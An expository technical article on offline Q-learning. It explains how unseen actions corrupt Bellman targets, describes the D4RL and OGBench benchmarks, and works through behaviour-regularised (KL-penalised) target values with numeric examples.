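# Behaviour-regularised target values in offline Q-learning

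## Offline Q-learning, Bellman targets and behaviour policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect reward. Offline Q-learning is a family of reinforcement learning methods that estimate how good each action is in each situation from a fixed record of past decisions, without taking any new actions while they learn. Their central difficulty is that the estimate for one action often depends on the estimated value of another action that nobody ever took. Training moves each estimate towards a target value. One way to address the difficulty is to use behaviour-regularised target values, which fall when the policy being learned departs from the choices in the record.

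### States, actions and values

At each step, an agent observes a state $s$, such as the joint angles of a robot or a patient's test results, and takes an action $a$. It then receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to the next state $s'$. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that maximises total reward over the whole run.

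That requires some way of weighing reward now against reward later. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, does this: the return from time 0 is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which slightly favours reaching it sooner. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the run never ends.

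The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ even if $\pi$ would not choose it, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The state value is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by the probability that $\pi$ chooses each action. Q-values are more useful for making decisions because an agent can use them to compare the available actions.

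The return from one step equals the reward at that step plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, and Q-learning turns this fact into a training rule. Take one transition $(s, a, r, s')$, compute

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

and move $Q(s,a)$ some way towards $y$. The number $y$ is the Bellman target. Only $r$ in it is an observation. The rest is the learner's own current estimate, and training estimates on other estimates in this way goes by the name of bootstrapping.

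A small example from the same overview illustrates bootstrapping. Three states lie in a line with a goal beyond the third, the only reward is 1 for entering the goal, $\gamma$ is 0.9, all Q-values start at zero, and each update replaces the old value with the target. The first time the agent steps from the third state into the goal, the Q-value of that step becomes 1, because the episode ends there and the target is the reward alone. In the next episode, the step from the second state to the third earns no reward, but its target is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. One episode later, the step out of the first state, which also earns no reward, gets a value of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. This value is correct because the estimate it came from was correct. If the third state's value had wrongly been 10, the same updates would have given the second state's step a value of 9 and the first state's step a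 value of 8.1.

The maximum in the target is easy to compute when there are four actions and hard when an action is a vector of motor torques. Actor-critic methods avoid it by training a policy (the actor) alongside the Q-function (the critic), and the policy supplies the next action:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

A separate update then trains the policy to favour actions with high Q-values. As the policy learns to maximise $Q$, it moves towards the action that the maximum would pick, so the two targets are more similar than they look on paper. Both depend on the next action that the current estimates rate highest, and "offline Q-learning" here covers both.

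In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. The target then usually comes from a target network, a lagged copy of the Q-network often written $\bar{Q}$. If the same network supplied both the prediction and the target, every update would also shift the target. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these correlated changes can make training diverge.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

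The Q-learning update does not depend on how the action $a$ was chosen. The transition may come from an older version of the policy, a human operator or a completely different controller, which is why the method is called off-policy. With a table of values and suitably shrinking step sizes, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal Q-values if every state-action pair comes up infinitely often. An agent that keeps acting can work towards this condition by exploring, but an agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot collect the pairs that are missing from it.

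In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define the offline problem as learning the best possible policy from a static set of transitions, without gathering any more. The policy is judged by the reward it earns when run in the environment. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. Moving to the offline setting requires almost no change to the code, since it only means filling the buffer of past experience with the dataset and setting the number of new steps to zero, but the results can change a great deal. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) point out that ordinary off-policy methods rely on further interaction to correct their mistakes. If such a method overestimates an action's value, the agent eventually tries the action, receives less reward than predicted, and lowers the estimate. Offline,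 the agent cannot try the action, so the estimate stays too high.

People accept this handicap because many fields have plenty of records but little freedom to experiment. Treatment histories show what physicians did and how patients fared, but letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable. Running a robot is slow and costly, while a laboratory may already have years of data from earlier tasks. Recommendation systems log huge numbers of interactions, but Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) note in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the operators of these systems may release a new policy only rarely and after extensive testing.

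Behaviour cloning avoids value estimates by using supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state. It therefore copies bad decisions along with good ones. A value function offers a way to tell them apart and to combine parts of different trajectories. If one recorded trajectory leads from A to B and another from B to C, a learner can construct a route from A to C that appears nowhere in the data. This is called stitching. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and might learn from those records to make one with onions and carrots. To do better than the recorded behaviour, however, the policy must sometimes act differently from it, and the data are least informative about those actions.

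Wu and colleagues define the behaviour policy, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$, as the conditional distribution of actions given the state in the dataset. The definition applies however many people or programs collected the data. Suppose two physicians see the same kind of patient equally often, and one always prescribes drug A while the other always prescribes drug B. The behaviour policy for that state then gives each drug a probability of one half. So $\pi_b$ describes the data, and may not be a policy that any agent follows.

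The support of the behaviour policy in a state is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. In the example, the support is A and B, and a third drug, C, is outside it. An out-of-distribution action is one that is absent, or almost absent, from the data for a state. In practice, an action can be in the support and still be out-of-distribution. If the data came from a controller with added Gaussian noise, the support includes every action, but an action ten standard deviations from the controller's choice will not appear in a million steps. A Q-network will still output a value for it. Extrapolation error is the error in such values, where the data do not cover the state and action, and regularised targets are meant to limit it.

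### Divergences between policies

A divergence is a function that takes two probability distributions and returns zero if they are the same and a positive number if they differ. The one that comes up most often in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a learned policy and a behaviour policy in a single state it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_b) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log \pi_b(a \mid s)\big].$$

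The KL divergence of the learned policy from the behaviour policy is how much higher an action's log-probability is under the learned policy than under the behaviour policy, averaged over actions drawn from the learned policy.

Suppose a robot at a junction goes left 90% of the time in the data and right 10%. If the learned policy goes each way half the time, the left turn contributes $0.5 \times \ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.29$ and the right turn $0.5 \times \ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80$, for a total of 0.51. The totals for other policies at the same junction are as follows.

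| Learned policy (left, right) | KL divergence from (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.76 |
| 0, 1 | 2.30 |

A policy that never takes the rare right turn has a small divergence from the behaviour policy, while one that never takes the common left turn has a large divergence, even though the right turn is well within the support. If the right turn appears in the data only one time in a thousand, the half-and-half policy's divergence rises from 0.51 to 2.76. If the robot never turned right in the data, the divergence is infinite for any policy that sometimes does. Reversing the order of the policies in the original example, so that the behaviour policy comes first, changes the half-and-half policy's divergence from 0.51 to 0.37.

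Wu and colleagues also try the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy, which is estimated from samples of the two distributions without a formula for either. In their regularised target, the value penalty is such a divergence multiplied by a weight $\alpha$.

### The benchmarks: D4RL and OGBench

Most of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from two collections of simulated tasks. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) pairs each dataset, typically a million steps long, with a simulator in which researchers run the finished policy. Fu, Nachum and colleagues chose simulators because a new policy takes actions that the old data lack, so a fair test on a real system means collecting more data from it. They judged the statistical alternatives not yet reliable enough.

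The D4RL tasks that papers report most are locomotion tasks for three simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Their datasets differ in who produced them:

- "random" data come from an untrained policy;
- for "medium" data, Fu and colleagues trained an agent online, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of the half-competent result;
- "medium-replay" holds everything that agent had stored during training up to that point, only 100,000 to 200,000 steps;
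- "medium-expert" mixes expert and inferior data in equal parts.

AntMaze replaces the plain running task with a four-legged robot that has to reach a goal in a maze and earns a reward only on arrival. To collect the data, a planner picked waypoints and a trained walking policy followed them, often towards places other than the test goal, so a learner has to combine parts of different runs. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. The "human" datasets for these tasks contain 25 demonstrations each. The kitchen tasks also use human demonstrations, and their "mixed" dataset includes no run that completes the whole task.

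Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A score of 0 corresponds to the average return of an agent that acts uniformly at random, and 100 to the return of a reference expert. If random play had a return of 200 and the expert 3,200, a policy with a return of 1,700 would score 50. A policy that beats the reference scores above 100. For locomotion tasks, the reference is a trained agent; for the simpler Maze2D tasks, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data; and for AntMaze, it is an estimate of the best possible score. Because the reward in AntMaze is all or nothing, the score there is roughly the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

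D4RL was still the default benchmark in late 2026, but its underlying software was no longer maintained. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated its navigation and manipulation data on current simulators and published new baseline scores. Some of these scores are not directly comparable with those in older papers. The new point-maze task has varying goals, whereas the original had a fixed one. Their separate locomotion collection uses stronger experts (1.49 times the D4RL reference on Walker2d), so a score of 100 there means a higher return. They also report each run's best checkpoint. Finding it requires a simulator, which someone working from hospital records does not have, so these scores probably overstate the methods' performance somewhat.

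The new scores also show how much results depend on the dataset rather than the task. On Adroit's ball-moving task, behaviour cloning averages 36.1, but it scores 1.5 with the human demonstrations and 106.7 with the expert data.

OGBench is newer and harder than D4RL. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) designed it for goal-conditioned learning, in which a single policy has to reach whatever goal it receives. It has 85 datasets over eight types of environment. Four involve locomotion. In three of these, a point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid moves through mazes, and in the fourth the four-legged robot dribbles a ball. In three other types, a robot arm stacks cubes, operates drawers and windows that lock and unlock with buttons, or solves a grid puzzle by pressing buttons that toggle their neighbours. The eighth is a drawing task. The longest humanoid maze takes about 3,000 steps to solve,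 compared with about 400 for the longest AntMaze task in D4RL.

Scripted or trained controllers produced nearly all the data, and Park and colleagues deliberately varied how they collected the maze data. The "navigate" sets come from a noisy expert that walks to random goals. The "stitch" sets contain only short trips, so a learner must join up to eight of them to finish a task. The "explore" sets record near-random wandering with heavy action noise. This behaviour is poor but gives high coverage, meaning the data include a large share of the states and actions a good policy might visit. For the robot arm, the "play" data come from a script that manipulates objects in no particular order.

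For ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which maximises one reward, the benchmark has "singletask" variants. Each variant fixes one of an environment's five evaluation goals and recomputes the rewards in the dataset for that goal. Recent papers use these variants. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses five locomotion and five manipulation environments as its standard set, which gives 50 tasks. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the usual measure is the success rate, the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reaches it. Unlike a normalised score, the success rate needs no reference expert, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that reaches the goal slowly from one that goes straight there.

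## How unseen actions corrupt the Bellman target

An offline Q-learner fits its value function at the state-action pairs in the dataset, but the targets for that fit can depend on values at other pairs. A recorded transition $(s, a, r, s')$ gives the reward and next state that followed action $a$ in state $s$. The learner chooses the next action $a'$ used in the target, and the dataset may contain no example of $a'$ in $s'$.

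During training, the action in a Bellman target may be missing from the data, but the next state $s'$ never is, because it comes from a recorded transition. A trained policy may reach states missing from the data when it is run, but those states never enter a training target.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term extrapolation error for the resulting mistakes in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, and traced it to three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to $(s', a')$, so the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. In a random environment, a few recorded outcomes may misrepresent the probability of each next state. Training also weights each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the network may fit a rare pair badly even when the data include it.

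### A next state with three actions

Suppose that three actions are available in $s'$, with these probabilities and values:

| Action | Behaviour probability | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.699 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.300 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 0.001 | 2 | 40 |

The learned values are exact for the two common actions and far too high for the rare action, C. Although C is in the support of the behaviour policy, it is out-of-distribution in practice because a dataset with 200 visits to $s'$ has an 82% chance of containing no example of it.

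Suppose the reward for the transition into $s'$ is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. The best action in $s'$ is B, so the correct target is $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$. The learner uses the highest learned value instead and gets $0.9 \times 40 = 36$.

The bad estimate distorts the target this much only because the learner maximises. If the target averaged the learned values, weighted by the behaviour probabilities, the error of 38 at C would raise it by just 0.03, from 9.53 to 9.57. Extrapolation errors can go in either direction, but mainly overestimates affect the maximum. If the network had instead underestimated C by 38, giving it a value of −36, the maximum would still have been 12 and the target still 10.8.

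An actor-critic method reaches the same inflated target more gradually. If its policy gives C a probability $p$ and B the rest, the target is $10.8 + 25.2p$, which is 13.3 when $p$ is 0.1. The policy update then raises $p$, and the target rises with it. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, describes this loop, in which overestimates at unseen actions inflate the target and the inflated values push the policy towards those actions.

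We can expect high values away from the data because most Q-networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far from its training data, such a network is close to linear, so values that are rising at the edge of the data keep rising beyond it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested how this affects maximisation. The experiment trained Q-functions using only recorded next actions in the targets, so that unrecorded actions could not affect them, and then searched for the highest-valued action in each state. On D4RL's medium Hopper data, the recorded actions had an average length of 0.62, where 1 is the longest possible, and the highest-valued actions averaged 0.95. On two AntMaze datasets, the averages were 0.81 for recorded actions and 0.98 to 0.99 for the highest-valued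 ones. The maximum therefore tends to lie near the boundary of the action space, where there is little data to check it against, although these lengths do not prove that the values were wrong, since an extreme action is sometimes the right one.

### How the error reaches earlier states

Once training has moved $Q(s,a)$ to 36, the error has spread from the unseen action to a pair that may appear in the data thousands of times, and whose value is now too high by 25.2. If another recorded transition leads into $s$ with no reward, and $a$ still has the highest estimated value there, the pair before it gets a value of 32.4 instead of 9.72. Under the same conditions, the pair before that gets 29.16 instead of 8.75. Discounting shrinks the error at each step, but slowly when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 28 in the best value at $s'$ would still add more than 10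 to the value a hundred steps earlier.

These errors change the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent in $s$ has an alternative action whose true and learned values are both 20. The learned values favour going to $s'$, where the policy takes C, so the agent gets a discounted value of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ instead of 20.

The training loss does not reveal any of this. When $Q(s,a)$ and its target are both 36, their difference, the temporal-difference (TD) error, is zero. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about long tasks, where small errors accumulate until early states have badly wrong values even though the TD loss is small.

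Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the process into a recursion. Let $Q^*$ be the optimal Q-function and $Q_k$ the estimate after $k$ rounds of training. Write $\zeta_k(s,a)$ for the total error $|Q_k(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|$, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ for the fitting error, the distance between $Q_k(s,a)$ and the target that $Q_{k-1}$ supplied. When $(s,a)$ always leads to the same $s'$,

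$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s', a').$$

The proof takes two steps. The new estimate differs from its target by $\delta_k$. The target differs from the optimal value by at most $\gamma$ times the largest error at $s'$, because the maximum of a state's Q-values cannot change by more than the largest change in any one of them. In the example, the fit at $(s,a)$ is perfect and the largest error at $s'$ is 38, so the bound is 34.2. The actual error is 25.2, since the best alternative to C has a value of 12.

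The Bellman target takes a maximum over all actions, including those with no training examples to reduce the fitting error. Repeated updates accumulate these errors, discounted by $\gamma$ at each step. If each error is at most $\delta$, the total is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Fujimoto and colleagues set out to show that the trouble lies in learning from someone else's data, and does not simply come from bad data or a weak algorithm. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, which was then a standard choice for continuous control. In the simulated Hopper task, and in further tasks with other bodies, they trained DDPG agents offline on three kinds of data:

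- For the "final buffer" data, one DDPG agent trained online for a million steps with heavy noise added to its actions. A new agent then learned from everything the first had stored.
- In the "concurrent" setting, two agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only one of them acted, with mild noise, and both learned from the same growing store of its experience.
- For the "imitation" data, a fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million transitions for a new agent to learn from.

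In all three settings, the offline agent did worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With the expert data, it soon moved to actions the expert would not take, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn. The expert data made the problem worse because it contained few examples of mistakes.

The concurrent setting is the most informative. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same data at the same time, yet the passive agent performed much worse in every trial, while the acting agent's values stayed stable. Only the acting agent could correct its overestimates by trying the actions. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can even help online, because it leads the agent to explore what it knows least about. The passive agent's overestimates had no effect on which data were collected. The experiment cannot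 show how much of the gap came from missing actions and how much from actions that were present but too rare for a good fit.

A smaller test also supports the diagnosis. The same researchers trained DDPG on only 5,000 steps from a random policy in each of two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned successfully. In tasks this small, random behaviour covers most of what an agent could do, so the targets rarely depend on anything missing from the data.

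Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on larger tasks. They compared datasets of a million steps from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies. Their standard learner, an actor-critic method called TD3, often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. A random policy gives every action the same probability, so no action is out-of-distribution. Random and near-optimal policies also visit different states, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of unseen actions.

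Kumar and colleagues' gridworld experiment avoids that confound by keeping the data fixed. The agent must get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right and occasionally takes a random step. With ordinary targets, large errors spread from the rarely tried actions into the well-covered part of the grid. When the researchers allowed the targets to use only next actions with reasonable support in the data, the errors stayed where the data were thin. Targets that followed the behaviour policy also limited the spread, but they gave the values of a policy that goes to the wrong corner. Both groups of researchers built methods, BCQ and BEAR, that restrict the next action.

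### Sampling noise, online overestimation and more data

More records of $(s,a)$ reduce sampling noise but not the error in the example. If rewards and next states are random, the average target over $n$ records typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times more data cuts the difference to a tenth. In the example, the average target is still 36 with a million copies of the same transition into $s'$.

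Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, prove a bound with one part for sampling error and another for unseen actions. It limits the difference between the target computed from samples and the target computed from the true transition probabilities, using the same Q-function in both. In the example, both targets are 36, so their difference is zero. A small bound therefore does not mean that the Q-function is right about C.

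Q-learning overestimates online as well, because the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. More experience reduces the noise and therefore the bias. TD3 reduces the bias further by training two Q-networks and using the smaller of their estimates in the target, which works well when the networks make independent mistakes. But where neither network has data, both may extend the same upward trend. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the learner that failed on near-optimal data already used two networks in this way.

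More data of the same kind would do little to correct the value of C in the example. Another thousand visits to $s'$ would add about 699 examples of A and 300 of B, whose values are already correct, but only one of C. Examples of C would eventually accumulate with enough visits, but if the behaviour policy never took C, no amount of its data would contain one. A few dozen deliberate trials of C would be enough to correct its value, but offline learning doesn't allow them. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training soft actor-critic, another standard method, on different amounts of expert data for HalfCheetah. The learned policies had negative returns and enormous positive Q-values, and adding samples did not eliminate the discrepancy.

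Bootstrapping can still cause problems when the dataset covers every action. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a task like a combination lock, with up to 4,096 states in a line and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The datasets covered the lock uniformly, so there were no unseen actions. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using a value estimate. The two had similar TD errors, but the ordinary version had much larger errors in its Q-values, and these grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

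Bootstrapping accumulates any errors in the fitted Q-function, and unseen actions are an especially bad source of them. A target that discourages unseen actions addresses that source, but ordinary fitting errors still accumulate over long tasks largely as before. This may be part of the reason when such a method does poorly on the longest OGBench mazes.

### When the values diverge

In the example, C's learned value stays at 40 while the error spreads. In a neural network it usually changes, because the same parameters produce all the Q-values, so updating one shifts others. A two-state problem from Fujimoto and colleagues illustrates the possible effects. In the first state, an action we'll call "push" earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, "return" earns nothing and leads back to the first. The data contain only these two transitions, which are the optimal behaviour.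 With $\gamma = 0.9$, push in the first state is worth 5.26 and return in the second is worth 4.74.

The data contain no example of push in the second state, where it earns nothing. A learner that judges an action by its results in other states will copy the value 5.26 to this pair, prefer push to return, and keep pushing. This policy is bad even though the values of both recorded pairs are correct. If the targets also use the copied value, the recorded values become wrong too. The update for push in the first state becomes $Q = 1 + 0.9\,Q$, whose solution is 10, nearly twice the true value. If the network's generalisation makes the copy 20% larger than the original, the update becomes $Q = 1 + 1.08\,Q$, and repeating it makes $Q$ grow without limit.

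Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this kind of growth self-excitation and derive a condition for it. Suppose one update raises $Q(s,a)$ by 1 and, as a side effect, raises $Q(s',C)$ by 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target rises by 1.35, so the estimate ends up further from its target and the next update is larger. For a single transition, the values diverge when $\gamma$ times the side effect exceeds the direct effect. For a whole dataset, the side effects form a matrix, and the sign of its largest eigenvalue determines whether the values diverge. In a plain ReLU network, Yue and colleagues found that changing the output at one point could change the output at a distant point about 4.5 times as much, which explains why extreme actions are so dangerous. In one run, they correctly predicted from steps 450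 to 500 that the values would blow up at step 605.

Their analysis leaves out target networks and policy constraints, but the later experiments suggest that such constraints do not always prevent divergence. Yue and colleagues trained several offline methods on a random 10% or 1% of the transitions in D4RL's locomotion datasets. Values diverged in every method they tested, including methods that constrain the policy or lower the values of unseen actions. Complete trajectories restrain divergence somewhat because the record that follows a transition trains a value at $s'$ directly, and random sampling removes many of those records.

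In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) extend the stability condition to Adam, the optimiser that most of these methods use. The condition is exact only for a simplified late stage of training in which the chosen next actions and the network's pattern of generalisation have stopped changing. They tracked it in TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that adds a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's objective. On the medium-expert Walker2d data, the condition held and training converged. On Adroit's pen task, which has 25 human demonstrations, the condition stopped holding and the values exploded. By their analysis, ordinary supervised learning rarely fails like this because its targets are fixed, so an update cannot move them.

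Yue and colleagues favour layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each hidden layer and weakens the link between recorded actions and distant ones. When they added it to Diffusion-QL, an offline method that also has a behaviour-cloning term, the average AntMaze score rose from 29.6 to 80.8. This shows that some of what earlier work blamed on unseen actions depended on how the network generalises. But even when values are stable, the wrong action can still have the highest one. When *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* repeated its search for the highest-valued actions with layer normalisation, the average lengths of those actions were still between 0.94 and 0.99. In the three-action example, normalisation might stop C's value from climbing past 40, but 40 is still more than 12, so the target is still 36.

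## The regularised target: definition and fixed point

In the three-action example, the learner uses C's estimated value of 40 in full, although the behaviour policy takes C only once in a thousand visits. Wu and colleagues leave the estimate alone and subtract a cost for departing from the data. For a policy $\pi$, they define the penalised value

$$V_\alpha^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(r_t - \alpha\, D(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t), \pi_b(\cdot\mid s_t))\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

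where $D$ is a divergence and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. This is the ordinary state value, except that each step's reward is lower by $\alpha$ times the divergence in that state. The matching Bellman target is

$$y = r + \gamma\big[\bar{Q}(s', a') - \alpha\, D(\pi(\cdot\mid s'), \pi_b(\cdot\mid s'))\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

The subtracted term, $\alpha D$, is the value penalty, and the rest is the usual actor-critic target. When $D$ is the KL divergence, the single draw of $a'$ also gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence, namely $\log \pi(a'\mid s') - \log \pi_b(a'\mid s')$. A separate update trains the policy to maximise its average Q-value minus the same penalty.

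The target for $Q(s,a)$ does not penalise the recorded action $a$, because $Q(s,a)$ is conditioned on that action. The penalty applies to the policy's choice in $s'$, and bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states as it would any negative reward.

With $\alpha = 5$ and the KL divergence, a policy that always takes C in the example has an average learned value of 40. Its divergence from the behaviour policy is $\ln(1/0.001) = 6.91$, so its penalised value is $40 - 34.5 = 5.5$. A policy that copies the behaviour policy has no penalty, and its penalised value is 10.63. The penalty makes always taking C a poor choice instead of the best one, but it does not correct the error in the estimate of 40.

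### KL control, dialogue and soft actor-critic

Penalising departures from a default is older than offline reinforcement learning. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov studied a controller that changes the transition probabilities of a system that would otherwise drift at random. The penalty at each step is the KL divergence between the changed and the original probabilities, and the controller cannot create a transition whose original probability is zero. The optimal probabilities are the original ones reweighted by an exponential of the next state's value. This makes the Bellman equation linear after a change of variables, which was Todorov's main interest. The approach became known as KL control.

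Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, applied the penalty to a policy's action probabilities and put it inside the Q-learning update. They aimed to reduce the overestimation caused by maximising over noisy estimates early in online learning. The reference policy was usually uniform, and the penalty weakened as experience accumulated.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) describe their work as the first to use KL control for learning from a fixed batch without exploration. Their data were 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies from conversations with over 40 dialogue models. Each action chose the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The rewards came mostly from signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive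 sentiment, laughter and longer exchanges. The penalty measured the policy's divergence from a language model pre-trained on ordinary text.

Without the penalty, Q-learning collected reward easily by asking a question in every turn and always using the maximum length. Ninety crowd workers then chatted with the resulting systems and rated them on five seven-point scales. The average total was 11.9 for plain batch Q-learning and 14.0 for Q-learning with the KL penalty. The penalised systems also drew warmer reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no better. The experiment therefore supports the penalty as a way to stop Q-learning from ruining a good starting policy, but gives less evidence about improving on that policy.

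The reference in that work was a pretrained model, while the data came from many models. One variant averaged several of these models, which brings the reference closer to the behaviour policy. Wu and colleagues use the behaviour policy as the reference and allow any divergence.

They also point out the similarity to soft actor-critic. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, give the value of the next state in that method as

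$$V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid s')\big].$$

The second term is $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and it encourages an online agent to explore. The KL version of the regularised target has the same term and adds $\alpha \log \pi_b(a'\mid s')$. If the behaviour policy is uniform, the addition is a constant and the two methods prefer the same policies. Otherwise, it penalises actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes, which is crucial offline. In the example with $\alpha = 5$, the added term is $-34.5$ for C and $-1.8$ for A. With the entropy term alone, the best value is 40.03 and the target is 36.03, slightly worse than the 36 from the plain maximum.

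### The best policy under a KL penalty

For the KL divergence, the policy with the highest penalised value in a state has a closed form. Suppose the learner knows $\pi_b$ exactly, fix a state, and leave it out of the notation. Define

$$Z = \sum_a \pi_b(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi_\alpha(a) = \frac{\pi_b(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities $\pi_\alpha(a)$ add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every supported action,

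$$Q(a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\alpha(a)}{\pi_b(a)} + \alpha \log Z.$$

Now take any policy $\pi$ that stays within the support and substitute this expression for $Q$ into its penalised value. The terms in $\pi_b$ cancel, leaving

$$\sum_a \pi(a) Q(a) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_b) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_\alpha).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi = \pi_\alpha$ and lowers the total otherwise, so $\pi_\alpha$ is the unique best policy. A policy that leaves the support has an infinite divergence and cannot compete. The state value under the best policy is therefore

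$$V = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b}\big[e^{Q(a)/\alpha}\big].$$

The best policy multiplies each action's behaviour probability by a factor that grows with the action's Q-value. An action with probability zero under the behaviour policy keeps probability zero however high its Q-value is.

By the identity above, a policy that cannot match $\pi_\alpha$ falls short of the best regularised value by $\alpha$ times its divergence from $\pi_\alpha$. This matters for continuous actions because the actor is often a Gaussian with a single peak. If two very different actions are both common and good, $\pi_\alpha$ has two peaks and a single Gaussian cannot fit it well. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a diffusion model, which produces an action by removing noise from a random vector in small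 steps. The probability of the final action is hard to compute, so they sum the KL divergences of the individual steps instead, and prove that the best policy under this summed penalty is also the best under the original one.

### The three-action example at different penalty weights

With $\alpha = 5$, the three terms of $Z$ in the example are $0.699\,e^{2} = 5.16$ for A, $0.300\,e^{2.4} = 3.31$ for B and $0.001\,e^{8} = 2.98$ for C. They add up to 11.45, so the state value is $5 \ln 11.45 = 12.19$. The target is then $0.9 \times 12.19 = 10.97$, compared with 36 without the penalty.

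The table gives the same calculation for other weights. The last column shows what the target would be if the learned value of C were its true value, 2.

| $\alpha$ | State value | Target | Probability of C under $\pi_\alpha$ | Target with C's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 40 | 36 | 1 | 10.80 |
| 2 | 26.19 | 23.57 | 0.9995 | 9.75 |
| 5 | 12.19 | 10.97 | 0.26 | 9.62 |
| 10 | 10.82 | 9.74 | 0.019 | 9.57 |
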